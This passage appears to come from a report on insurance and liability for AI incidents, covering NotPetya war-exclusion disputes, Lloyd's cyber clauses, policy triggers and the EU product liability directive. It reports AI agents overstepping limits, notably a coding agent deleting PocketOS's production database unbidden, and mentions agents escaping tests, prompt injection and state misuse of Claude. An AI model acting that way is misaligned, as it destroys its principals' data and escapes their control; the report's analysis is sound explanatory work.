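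The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear a further appeal. The remaining insurers settled on 3 January 2024, just before oral argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential. The appeal ruling therefore stands, but it comes from an intermediate court in one state and concerns one wording of the exclusion.

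### Was the ruling right?

Kennedys wrote its critique for insurers after the trial ruling and before the appeal. It points out that the word "traditional" appears nowhere in the exclusion. The wording does not mention bombs or aircraft either, yet it plainly covers a state's air raid, so Kennedys sees no reason why insurers should have had to mention malware. This is a good answer to the trial judge's complaint that the insurers had not updated their wording. It is a weaker answer to the appeal court, which required a link to military action but no particular weapon.

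Kennedys also objected that the trial court had ignored the word "hostile". The appeal court addressed the word and rightly rejected the insurers' definition. If any government act of ill will counted as hostile, the exclusion would apply even to damage done by an official who vandalised a warehouse out of spite.

The appeal court's ruling is easier to challenge on the facts. The court described NotPetya as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". Yet US prosecutors charged officers of a military unit, and the White House linked the attack to the conflict in Ukraine. If they were right, the attack was more closely connected to military action than the court allowed. The civilian target does not rule out that connection, because the milk plant near Saigon was also civilian. The court could reply that the flare came from a combat operation and the software update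 did not. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends partly on who carried out the attack and why, so attribution was more relevant than the court suggested.

Policyholders' lawyers welcomed the trial ruling. In *Lessons from Merck v. Ace*, Moss and Cummings emphasise the ordinary meaning of the words and what the customer could reasonably expect. They work for Reed Smith, which later filed a brief supporting Merck on behalf of a policyholders' group. Their argument fits these policies well. The insurers had expressly agreed to cover corrupted data, and a group of insurance law scholars told the appeal court that clauses excluding or limiting cyber losses had been readily available. Insurers that could have used such a clause have little excuse for relying on an old, general phrase.

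The appeal to reasonable expectations is weaker. Courts developed such rules partly to protect customers who cannot negotiate, and a multinational company buying $1.75 billion of cover is not an obvious example. Moss and Cummings also call the exclusion "unusual". Applying a war exclusion to malware was unusual, but the experts in the case agreed that insurers had used such exclusions for centuries.

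### Mondelez v. Zurich

Mondelez, a food company, said that it lost more than 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya. It claimed $100 million from Zurich American and sued in an Illinois state court in October 2018 after the insurer refused to pay. The exclusion in Mondelez's policy, reproduced in a presentation by Masters (2022), was almost identical to the one in Merck's.

This case went to a jury, which had to decide whether the conflict between Russia and Ukraine brought the claim within the exclusion. It also had to decide how many policy limits applied, because two separate releases of NotPetya had hit Mondelez's systems. A limit caps what an insurer pays, so the number of limits could change the size of the claim even if everyone agreed on who was responsible.

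The jury never decided whether the war exclusion applied, because Mondelez and Zurich settled on 27 October 2022, the day the two-week trial was due to close (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). They did not disclose the terms, so the settlement is not evidence that either side had the better reading of the exclusion.

### The new exclusions

Insurers responded by rewriting their exclusions. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates provide insurance, issued a bulletin requiring standalone cyber policies sold there to exclude certain losses from state-backed cyberattacks, starting on 31 March 2023. Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber attack insurance exclusions* reports that the exclusion also had to define its key terms and give the parties a "robust basis" for attributing an attack to a state.

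Lloyd's was worried that one attack could produce claims from very many customers at once. In a later bulletin, *State backed cyber attack wordings*, Turk (2024) accepts that not every state-backed attack poses this risk to the whole market, and that other events can pose it too. A state's involvement is therefore only a rough guide to the losses that insurers fear. Most of the permitted clauses add a test of how much damage the attack did.

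The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) published four model clauses in late 2021 and replaced them in January 2023. Its *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023) explains that each new clause has an "A" version with a rule for attribution and a "B" version without one. The reinsurer Munich Re published a rival clause, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023). The LMA and Munich Re clauses differ mainly in how much weight they give a government's opinion.

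| Clause | Evidence that a state was responsible | If no government has named a state |
|---|---|---|
| LMA, 2021 | Mainly whether the government of the country containing the affected computers blames another state | The insurer may draw a reasonable inference, and pays nothing while the government is deciding. If the government takes too long or reaches no answer, the insurer must prove attribution with other evidence |
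| LMA "A" version, 2023 | Any objectively reasonable evidence available to the two sides, which may include a government's attribution | The same rule applies, and the insurer still has to prove its case |
| LMA "B" version, 2023 | No rule | The insurer must show Lloyd's that the parties have another way to settle attribution, or that they do not need one |
| Munich Re, 2023 | Attribution by the affected state comes first | The insurer may draw a reasonable inference. If the state takes too long or reaches no answer, the insurer must prove attribution with other evidence |

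The 2021 rule was harsh on policyholders. A company that had lost its computers could go unpaid while it waited for a government that had no duty to hurry, and the clause did not define how long a wait was too long. The 2023 "A" version removes that delay, but it does not say who decides if the insurer and policyholder read the same evidence differently, so a court or arbitrator may have to.

The best-known of the new clauses, LMA5567A, appears in the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dated 18 January 2023. It excludes three kinds of loss:

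- loss arising "directly or indirectly" from a war, defined as armed conflict involving physical force
- loss from a cyber operation carried out as part of a war or in immediate preparation for one
- loss from a cyber operation that has a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security or defence, or on its functioning because of disruption to an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities.

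The clause defines a cyber operation as the use of a computer system by a state, or by someone it directs or controls, to disrupt systems or to copy, alter or destroy information. The third exclusion does not apply to affected computers outside the country that suffered the major impact. The clause gives no figure for "major", such as a number of hospitals closed or a sum of money lost.

If Merck had claimed for NotPetya under a cyber policy with this clause, its insurers would first have had to prove that a state directed or controlled the attack, a question the New Jersey courts avoided. If the insurers could also show that the attack was part of a war between Russia and Ukraine, the second exclusion would have removed cover for every infected machine, including those in New Jersey. If they could not, they might have argued that NotPetya did major harm to Ukraine's essential services. If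 that argument had succeeded, Merck would have lost cover for its machines in Ukraine but kept it for those in the United States, unless the United States had suffered a major impact as well.

Lloyd's has tightened its rules since then. From July 2024 it banned new policies that lack a compliant exclusion. From January 2025 it also banned clauses that let companies outside the warring states keep cover for cyberattacks that are part of a war. Syndicates may still sell that cover as a separate and explicit product. American insurers have been slower to change. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023) reports concern that they still relied on exclusions of a type drafted in 1938.

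### Disputes since the change

No court appears to have published a ruling on the new clauses as of late 2026. In *Cyber War Clauses*, the Lloyd's Market Association itself gives no advice on whether any of them will work as an exclusion.

An attack in March 2026 may test insurers' war exclusions. On 11 March a "wiper", malware that destroys data, shut down the global operations of Stryker, an American maker of medical devices. Araullo (2026) reports in *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* that Handala, a group linked to Iran, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems. Nobody demanded a ransom, and the United States and Israel were already at war with Iran.

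Insurance News' *Iran-linked cyberattack sparks policy debate* calls the attack "state-aligned". That label would not be enough for an insurer to apply the exclusion in LMA5567A, because hackers can support a government without taking orders from it. The insurer would need evidence that Iran directed or controlled the group.

Araullo's description of the LMA wording covers only the third exclusion, which tests whether an attack did major harm to a state's essential services. That would be hard to prove from one manufacturer's losses. The second exclusion applies to any cyber operation carried out as part of a war, however little damage it does. If an insurer could prove that Iran ordered the attack as part of its war effort, Stryker could lose cover even if American hospitals were barely affected.

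The result might also differ between insurers. The insurance broker Marsh has found clients with five or more different war exclusions in a single insurance programme. One layer of a company's insurance could therefore cover an attack that another excluded.

The most important recent ruling on war exclusions is *Nord Stream AG v Lloyd's Insurance Company S.A* (2026), in which England's Commercial Court considered the use of explosives to sabotage two gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea in September 2022. The owner had claimed €580 million, according to Mishcon de Reya's *War risks exclusions and indirect causation after Nord Stream* (2026). The owner's property policies excluded loss "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through, or in consequence of war".

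As in Merck's case, the insurers had to prove that the exclusion applied. This time they won, even though the judge made no finding about who had blown up the pipelines. She considered each suspect in turn and asked whether the war in Ukraine would have been a significant cause of the attack if that suspect were guilty:

- Ukraine, or Ukrainians acting without the state's approval, would have wanted to strike at Russia and its gas revenue, and no longer had to fear provoking an invasion.
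- Russia had no motive before the invasion, but afterwards could have wanted to punish Germany for supporting Ukraine.
- The United States had long opposed the pipelines, but the invasion removed its main reason for restraint and gave it a reason to threaten Russia.

The answer was yes each time, so the saboteur's identity made no difference. The insurers themselves thought Russia was an unlikely culprit, but the judge held that likelihood was not the issue. This reasoning is sound if the list of suspects is complete and every suspect leads to the same result. It would have failed if the evidence had left open the possibility of, say, a criminal gang with no interest in the war. Wikborg Rein's *Commercial Court upholds war exclusion in Nord Stream pipeline sabotage insurance claim* (2026) notes that the owner may appeal.

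The two courts reached opposite results mainly because the policies used different words. Merck's exclusion covered hostile or warlike acts, so the nature of the attack mattered, while Nord Stream's covered the indirect consequences of war and could apply even if the target was civilian. Both sides in the Nord Stream case also agreed that Russia and Ukraine were at war in 2022, whereas the New Jersey court saw no connection between NotPetya and any armed conflict.

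DWF's *Nord Stream judgment* suggests that the English court's reasoning may matter for state-backed cyberattacks. That reasoning could be particularly useful to insurers using LMA5567A, whose first exclusion also covers loss arising "indirectly" from a war. An insurer in a case like Stryker's might argue that the hackers attacked because of the war, so it does not have to prove who directed them. The policyholder could reply with good reason that the separate exclusion for wartime cyber operations would then add almost nothing, and courts are reluctant to treat part of a contract as pointless.

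### What carries over to AI incidents

The method from the Nord Stream case could save time after an AI incident. In the invented case of the mail agent that altered 200 customer records, the insurer and the company could list malfunction, misuse and attack, and check what the policy pays under each. If the policy covers corrupted records whatever the cause, they can settle the claim without agreeing on what happened. The company still needs to find the cause to fix the problem, but the insurer can pay before then.

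If the policy treats the causes differently, investigators need to know which distinction matters. Merck's policies included extra cover for losses from a computer failure, but only if the failure resulted from "a malicious act directed at" the insured company. Under that wording, a mistake by the company's own AI agent would not qualify but misuse by an employee might, even though both would leave the same altered records. Cyber insurers now face the question of whether an agent can commit a malicious act without a person directing it.

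War exclusions are a poor model for telling misuse, malfunction and attack apart, because they depend on the role of a state. The espionage campaign that GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, ran with Claude counts as misuse under the definitions used here. It could still be a cyber operation under LMA5567A, because the clause covers a state's use of a computer system whether or not anyone compromised that system. A criminal who hijacked Claude to steal the same files would have carried out an attack, but not a cyber operation. The break-in at Hugging Face would not have been a cyber operation either, even if an insurer had proved that the agents malfunctioned, because OpenAI is not a state.

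Proof that a state directed hackers often depends on secret intelligence, which is one reason insurers give weight to governments' statements. But a government may have no special knowledge of why an AI agent deleted a database. The developer is more likely to have the evidence, in transcripts and model versions that the insurer cannot see.

Everyone in the NotPetya cases accepted that the attack was deliberate. They argued about who was behind it and whether it resembled war. After an AI incident, there may be no attacker. A harder case would be one in which a state's AI agent went beyond its orders and wiped a foreign company's computers. LMA5567A requires that a state use a computer system "to" disrupt or destroy, which suggests a purpose. The company could argue that the state had no such purpose and that the exclusion therefore did not apply. The insurer would reply that the state controlled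 the agent. The transcripts that could settle the argument would belong to the state.

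## How insurance policies classify losses caused by AI

The war exclusion matters only when a state may have been involved. For most AI losses, payment depends first on whether the event fits a policy's description of covered events. The same damage can fall under different policies, or under none, depending on whether misuse, malfunction or attack caused it.

### The policies that might apply

In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four AI losses: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that harms somebody else, and an outage at a major AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) notes that the companies expected each loss to involve different policies but did not say which. The table lists what usually triggers each type of policy, though individual policies vary.

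| Policy | Usual trigger | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A security breach or, in some policies, an accidental system failure | An intruder steals an agent's login and copies customer data |
| Crime | Theft or fraud that costs the company money | A deepfake of the chief executive persuades an employee to pay a criminal |
| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | A claim that the company's technology or service failed a customer | A customer sues over an outage that an agent caused |
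| General liability | A claim for bodily injury, property damage, or certain other harms such as defamation | A company's chatbot publishes a false accusation |
| Product liability, often part of a US general liability policy | A claim that something the company sold caused injury or damage | An AI-controlled robot injures a buyer |
| Standalone AI cover | A failure that the policy lists | A model's accuracy falls below an agreed level |

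Crime policies and much of cyber insurance cover the company's own losses, while the three liability policies cover claims that others make against it.

### Security breach or system failure

The British insurer Beazley's sample cyber wording, *Policy wording and guidance*, defines a "security breach" as a "failure of computer security to prevent" events such as unauthorised access or infection by malicious code. A "system failure" is an "unintentional and unplanned interruption of computer systems" that did not result from a security breach.

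Either event triggers cover for income lost during a business interruption, after a waiting period, but only a security breach triggers cover for the cost of restoring data. If a company's own software wipes its files, the policy could pay for lost sales but not for restoring them.

Much depends on the word "unauthorized". The form covers access by an unauthorized person and also "the use of computer systems in an unauthorized manner". The second phrase does not mention an intruder, so it might cover an AI agent that breaks its instructions.

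The policy also pays for an expert to investigate a "reasonably suspected" breach. A company that finds that its database is gone can reasonably suspect a breach, so the insurer may pay for an investigation that later rules out part of the claim.

Other insurers use different terms. Part of Chubb's definition of a cyber incident refers to a "Network Security Failure", while CFC's *Cyber Proactive Response* (2025) covers legal and forensic help after a "cyber event". An investigator needs to check the definitions in the company's own policy before deciding which facts matter.

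### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a car-rental software company, lost its database without any sign of an intruder. The two first-hand accounts come from its founder, Crane, and its hosting company, Railway. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent encountered a credential mismatch in the testing environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent used a token that Crane had created to manage web domains; Crane had not realised that the token could also delete data.

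Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and agrees that the token was valid and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The two companies had reason to blame each other, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that both points are true.

Crane wrote that Railway did not offer tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab replied that it did, but conceded that the process made it hard to tell which kind to choose.

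When Crane wrote, Railway had not yet recovered the data, and the newest backup he could use was three months old. He spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports 30 hours of disruption.

*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that cyber policies are worded as if an intruder caused the loss, so a deletion made with valid credentials may not be covered. It calls this the "PocketOS problem". The warning is fair for the cost of restoring data but too broad for lost income, because Beazley's form covers interruptions with no intruder.

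Crane mentions lawyers but not an insurance claim. If PocketOS had held a policy with Beazley's wording, its first problem might have been that the database was on Railway's servers, because the cover for a company's own system failures excludes interruptions of "any third party computer system". Separate cover applies when a supplier's systems fail, if the two companies have a written contract. But Railway's service kept running and deleted one customer's data on request, so the insurer could argue that nothing at Railway had failed. PocketOS could reply that its database was part of Railway's systems and had stopped working.

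The cover for supplier failures also excludes data recovery costs, so PocketOS might have had trouble claiming them even if a hacker had deleted the database.

### One deletion with three causes

The cause's effect on coverage is easier to see if the company runs its own servers. Suppose an agent deletes such a company's database. Restoring the data costs $50,000, the company loses $200,000 in income after the waiting period, and its customers claim $150,000. These invented figures ignore deductibles. The table applies Beazley's sample definitions and assumes the company also has technology E&O insurance.

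| Cause | Restoring data ($50,000) | Lost income ($200,000) | Customers' claims ($150,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction: the agent chose to delete the data | Disputed, because there may have been no security breach | Cyber policy, as a system failure | Technology E&O |
| Misuse: an employee told the agent to delete it out of spite | Probably the cyber policy, because the employee used the system in an unauthorised manner | Cyber policy | Technology E&O, unless an exclusion for dishonest acts applies |
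| Attack: an outsider stole the agent's token and used it | Cyber policy | Cyber policy | Technology E&O, possibly with the liability part of the cyber policy |

The crime policy pays nothing in any of these cases because nobody stole money. General liability insurance probably pays nothing either, since it usually does not treat lost data as property damage. Standalone AI cover might pay after a malfunction if it lists an agent exceeding its instructions as a covered failure.

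The malfunction row is the hardest to classify. The company could argue that an agent whose instructions forbid destructive commands uses the system "in an unauthorized manner" when it runs one. The insurer would answer that computer security did not fail, because the security controls correctly accepted a valid token. The company's best reply is that leaving a token with unrestricted permissions in a file the agent could read was itself a security failure. If a court finds the wording ambiguous, it may favour the policyholder, as the New Jersey court did in Merck's case.

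Prompt injection is also harder to classify than a stolen token, because the outsider never logs in and a sentence of ordinary English may not count as malicious code. It still fits unauthorised use reasonably well, since the outsider has made the agent do something the company did not permit. To claim on that basis, the company would need the planted text as evidence. If somebody has deleted it, the incident looks like a malfunction and the company may not recover the $50,000. The company is more likely to recover the $200,000, because both a security breach and a system failure trigger that cover.

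Coverage under a crime policy can also depend on whether a person or an AI agent decided to pay. Beazley's form covers a payment an insured makes after relying in good faith on a fraudster's instructions. Its definition of an insured includes the company and its employees but does not mention software. If a fake invoice deceived an AI agent, the insurer might argue that no insured relied on the invoice, while the company would say the agent was acting on its behalf.

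### Whether an AI agent can be an attacker

Most cyber policies refer to unauthorised access by a person, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Navigating cyber risk*. Read literally, that wording could exclude a break-in by somebody else's AI agent, such as the one at Hugging Face. But an insurer would have a weak argument for refusing to pay on that basis, because insurers have long covered malware that spreads without a person directing each step, and the victim's losses are the same either way.

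By August 2026 insurers were revising the wording of their policies. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reported that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among those reviewing policies after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and attacked companies. One question was whether an autonomous system fits the definition of a cyber attacker.

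Most insurers were clarifying existing cover instead of adding exclusions. QBE said its cyber policies still cover the loss if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. That helps a company when an outside AI agent breaks into its systems, but much less when the company's own agent does damage with access it was given, because the dispute is then about whether a conventional incident occurred.

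Some executives were discussing exclusions for losses that a single model causes at many companies at once, and for costly decisions made by an agent that is working as designed. Some insurers may treat such a decision as a non-cyber event. "As designed" will be hard to apply to a language model, since its developer does not specify each decision in advance. An insurer could exclude almost any mistake by saying that the agent is designed to choose its own actions.

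Beazley introduced a clarifying amendment to its cyber policy in September. *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the amendment addresses attackers' use of AI but leaves open questions about the client's own use. It therefore helps a company in Hugging Face's position more than one in PocketOS's.

Coalition, another cyber insurer, had gone somewhat further in 2024. Its amendment recognises AI as a possible cause of a security failure or data breach, according to Gangcuangco's *Coalition boosts cyber policies with affirmative AI endorsement*. That wording would strengthen the claim of a policyholder whose AI agent exposed customer records, but a policyholder whose agent deleted records with a valid token would still have to show that security had failed.

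### Exclusions for generative AI

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The widest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to a summary by ISO's owner in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that deals with products and completed work (Carrier Management, 2026).

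These exclusions do not depend on whether the cause was misuse, malfunction or attack, so the insurer does not need to establish anyone's intent. If a company's chatbot defames somebody, CG 40 47 could apply whether the model invented the accusation, an employee requested it or an outsider planted it.

An insurer relying on a generative AI exclusion still has to show that the harm arose from generative AI. Suppose a delivery robot hits a visitor after a language model chose its route, but the robot's brakes were also worn. The insurer would attribute the collision to the route, while the company would attribute it to the brakes. The phrase "arising out of" often requires only a loose causal connection, which favours the insurer, but courts also tend to read exclusions narrowly. If a separate vision system missed the visitor, the parties might also dispute whether that system counts as generative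 AI. Investigators would then need logs from each component, much as they would without the exclusion.

National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes an exclusion that the insurer Berkley created for several specialty liability policies as the first "absolute" AI exclusion. It applies even to a company's statements about AI. If investors sue an executive for exaggerating what the company's AI can do, the exclusion could apply even though no AI system malfunctioned.

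PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that US states approved more than 80% of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion, but the approval rate does not show how many customers' policies include one.

### RAND's study of covered, excluded and silent losses

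In September 2026 the research organisation RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, reports that they read the policy forms that insurers file with US state regulators, along with incident databases, federal lawsuit records and state laws. They sorted insurers into three groups:

- Excluding insurers, such as Berkley, remove AI losses from some policies.
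- Covering insurers expressly include certain losses. Munich Re covers model underperformance and hallucination, for example, while AXA XL covers poisoned training data for firms that build AI applications.
- Silent insurers, the largest group, neither include nor exclude AI losses.

One insurer can belong to different groups for different types of policy. RAND identified the silent group by elimination, so its size is uncertain. The filings cover the "admitted" market, whose insurers submit their wording to state regulators. Some AI cover is sold outside that market, such as Coalition's amendment to its US surplus-lines policies. RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the ISO exclusions, although ISO's forms in general appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies.

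RAND is concerned that a policy that doesn't mention AI keeps cover possible but makes disputes more likely. A company whose loss fits the general wording may reasonably expect payment, but the result depends on language written without AI in mind. The malfunction row in the table above shows how a dispute could arise, because the insurer and the company can each make a respectable argument from the same sentence.

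Policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses also make it harder for insurers to know how much risk they have taken on. RAND warns that one flaw could affect many AI systems at once, or that many companies could depend on a model that fails. An insurer that has never decided whether its policies cover such losses cannot easily add up its exposure. In *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*, Rosanes reports Allianz Commercial's view that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure, because other losses are recorded under cyber, liability, and directors' and officers' policies.

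RAND lists six root causes of AI incidents and lawsuits. Model error, security vulnerabilities and malicious use roughly match malfunction, attack and misuse. The other three are copyright and information violations, violations of personal rights, and misconduct by management. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits that RAND examined, 150 concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models, so an insurer that planned only for rogue agents would miss most of that litigation.

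### Broad exclusions or explicit cover

A broad AI exclusion saves an insurer from paying for losses it cannot price, and often from arguing about why a model failed. But the customer may lose cover for an ordinary accident because AI played a small part. The exclusion also gives the customer a reason to keep poor records of what its AI did, since a detailed log could help the insurer refuse the claim. Explicit cover for AI failures instead gives the customer a reason to keep detailed logs, since they could support a claim.

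Abraham and Sharkey think fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that several kinds of liability insurance already cover AI without mentioning it, and predict that explicit cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They may be right that explicit cover will grow, but liability insurance pays for claims by other people, so it would not pay to restore a company's own database.

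AI cover could also grow slowly. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. It proposes a federal database of AI incidents, which would help insurers set prices if it recorded causes as well as damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues more optimistically that insurers could offer explicit cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Present limits can be much lower. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim.

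A policy that explicitly covers a cause of loss can still fail to pay out if the policyholder cannot prove that cause. For example, AXA XL's cover for poisoned training data is useful only if somebody can find the poisoning.

Insurers could avoid much of this by covering the result. A policy might pay whenever an agent deletes business data, unless a senior manager ordered the deletion. PocketOS could claim under this policy with a transcript and Railway's records, without proving why the model acted as it did. The insurer would need to charge a higher premium because the policy would cover more causes, and it could require tamper-resistant logs and limited permissions as conditions of cover. After paying, it could use those logs to decide whether to recover the money from the agent's maker, the hosting company or an intruder.

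## Product liability: defect, misuse and interference by others

An insurer that has paid for damage done by an AI agent can try to recover the money from the agent's maker, and a victim without insurance can sue the maker directly. The result depends partly on whether the cause was malfunction, misuse or attack, because each gives the maker a different defence.

In a hypothetical case, a family goes away in January and leaves an AI agent running its house. The agent turns off the heating during a frost, the pipes burst, and the flood does €30,000 of damage.

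### Negligence, strict liability and defects

If the family sues for negligence, it has to prove that the company selling the agent failed to take reasonable care, for instance by never testing it in freezing weather, and that this failure caused the flood. A company that tested carefully and still missed the fault could win. Under strict product liability, the family only has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the flood, no matter how careful the company was.

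Claimants often plead both strict liability and negligence. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco over a death, lists defective design and failure to warn twice, once under each theory. If a court decided that OpenAI's software was not a product, the negligence claims might survive.

American courts recognise three types of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. The family's copy of the software might have been corrupt, so that it read minus five degrees as plus five.
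- A design defect affects every copy. The agent might let a single command turn off the heating in a frost without asking anyone to confirm.
- A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning. The company might have known that the agent sometimes obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations, and not told its customers.

Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects. For design defects, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which raises many of the same questions as whether the maker took reasonable care. California law is more favorable to claimants. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

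### How each cause becomes an argument

A claimant who blames a malfunction will usually have to argue that the design was defective, because every customer of a hosted model gets the same weights. One bad output does not prove this, since all language models make mistakes. Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, expects courts to balance the alleged defect against the effect of a possible fix.

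Reruns can provide evidence for that comparison, as when Wang and colleagues found that requiring the user's confirmation prevented harm. A company could reply that an agent is barely useful if it asks before every step. That is a good argument against requiring confirmation to open a file, but a poor one against requiring it to turn off the heating in a frost.

It matters much less whether the malfunction was a mistake or misalignment, because the flood damage to the house is the same. The difference could still affect a negligence claim if the developer had seen the model ignore instructions in testing and released it anyway. In the United States, that knowledge might also lead to punitive damages.

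In product liability law, "misuse" means any use that the maker did not intend, including careless use with no harmful purpose. Misuse is generally not a defence if the maker could reasonably have foreseen it. People stand on chairs, so a chair maker should expect it. People also try to jailbreak chatbots, and a developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests has foreseen this. But foreseeability alone does not make a product defective. Makers of kitchen knives know that some people will use them as weapons, but they cannot prevent this without making the knives useless. The claimant still has to show what the maker should have done differently.

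OpenAI relies on a narrower kind of foreseeability in a case about the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the shooter planned and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. If the shooter's messages did not reveal the plan, this is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI should have alerted somebody. It is a weaker answer to a claim about design, because a designer has to anticipate the kinds of people who will use the product even without knowing what any one of them plans.

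After an attack, the maker can argue that the outsider's act broke the chain of causation. Courts tend to reject this argument if the maker should have guarded against that very act. A company that sells a lock which any key will open cannot put all the blame on the burglar. A company whose agent obeys a well-known form of prompt injection is in a similar position, though lock makers have better fixes available. The argument is stronger if, for example, a foreign intelligence service used an unknown flaw to alter one customer's copy of the weights.

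Some attacks can help the claimant prove a defect. Version 1.84.0 of Amazon's Q extension contained a hacker's prompt that Amazon never meant to release, so the extension departed from its intended design, as a product with a manufacturing defect does. If the code had run and injured somebody, Amazon's care in preparing the release might have been no defence to a strict liability claim. However, American product liability law generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law, so a business that lost only money would probably need another kind of claim.

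### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text applied "after 9 December" and the old rules covered products sold before that date, so neither covered the day itself. A correction in May 2026 brought that day under the new directive.

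Member states also have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Germany, for example, published a draft law in September 2025. A claimant generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline the family may have to rely on the old national law. Courts would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The directive counts software as a product, whether or not the customer pays for it. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that a recital in the directive's explanatory preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its own name on a product. An operator that sells a chatbot under its own brand therefore cannot simply send an injured customer to the developer of the underlying model, though the developer may also be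 liable as the maker of a defective component. An operator can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a model, for instance by fine-tuning it for a new and riskier purpose. Free, open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

The directive's limits on damage exclude most of the incidents described so far. It covers only damage suffered by people, not companies, and only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. PocketOS could not use it to claim for its booking database, nor could Hugging Face for the intrusion. A person could claim if the coding agent in the PocketOS incident had deleted their family photographs.

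A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and the directive lists several that matter for AI:

- how people could reasonably be expected to use the product
- its ability to learn after sale
- the effect of other products connected to it
- the security requirements that apply to it.

Poor security can itself be a defect. A later, safer version of a product does not on its own prove that the earlier one was defective.

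A maker can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If researchers publish a way to hijack the heating agent in March and the company has not fixed the flaw by the following January, the company cannot rely on the agent having seemed safe when the family bought it.

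A maker can also defend itself by proving that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This could protect a developer from liability for a new kind of failure. It is a poor defence to claims over prompt injection, because it fails if anyone could have discovered the weakness, even if nobody knew how to fix it. Member states may remove this defence for some products.

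If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the maker's liability to the victim stays the same. This rule is the clearest departure from the usual argument about intervening acts. An attacker's involvement therefore does not reduce the family's compensation if the agent was defective. The court may reduce or refuse compensation if the family was also at fault.

### Disclosure and presumptions

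The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A family cannot do much of this without the company's records, so the directive provides help in stages:

1. The family presents enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
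3. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.
4. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the family shows they are likely.

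The company can rebut any of these presumptions. An agent that turns off the heating in a frost without being asked has obviously malfunctioned, but the company could produce a log showing that somebody in the house gave the order. Either side can also request disclosure, so the company might ask for the family's phones.

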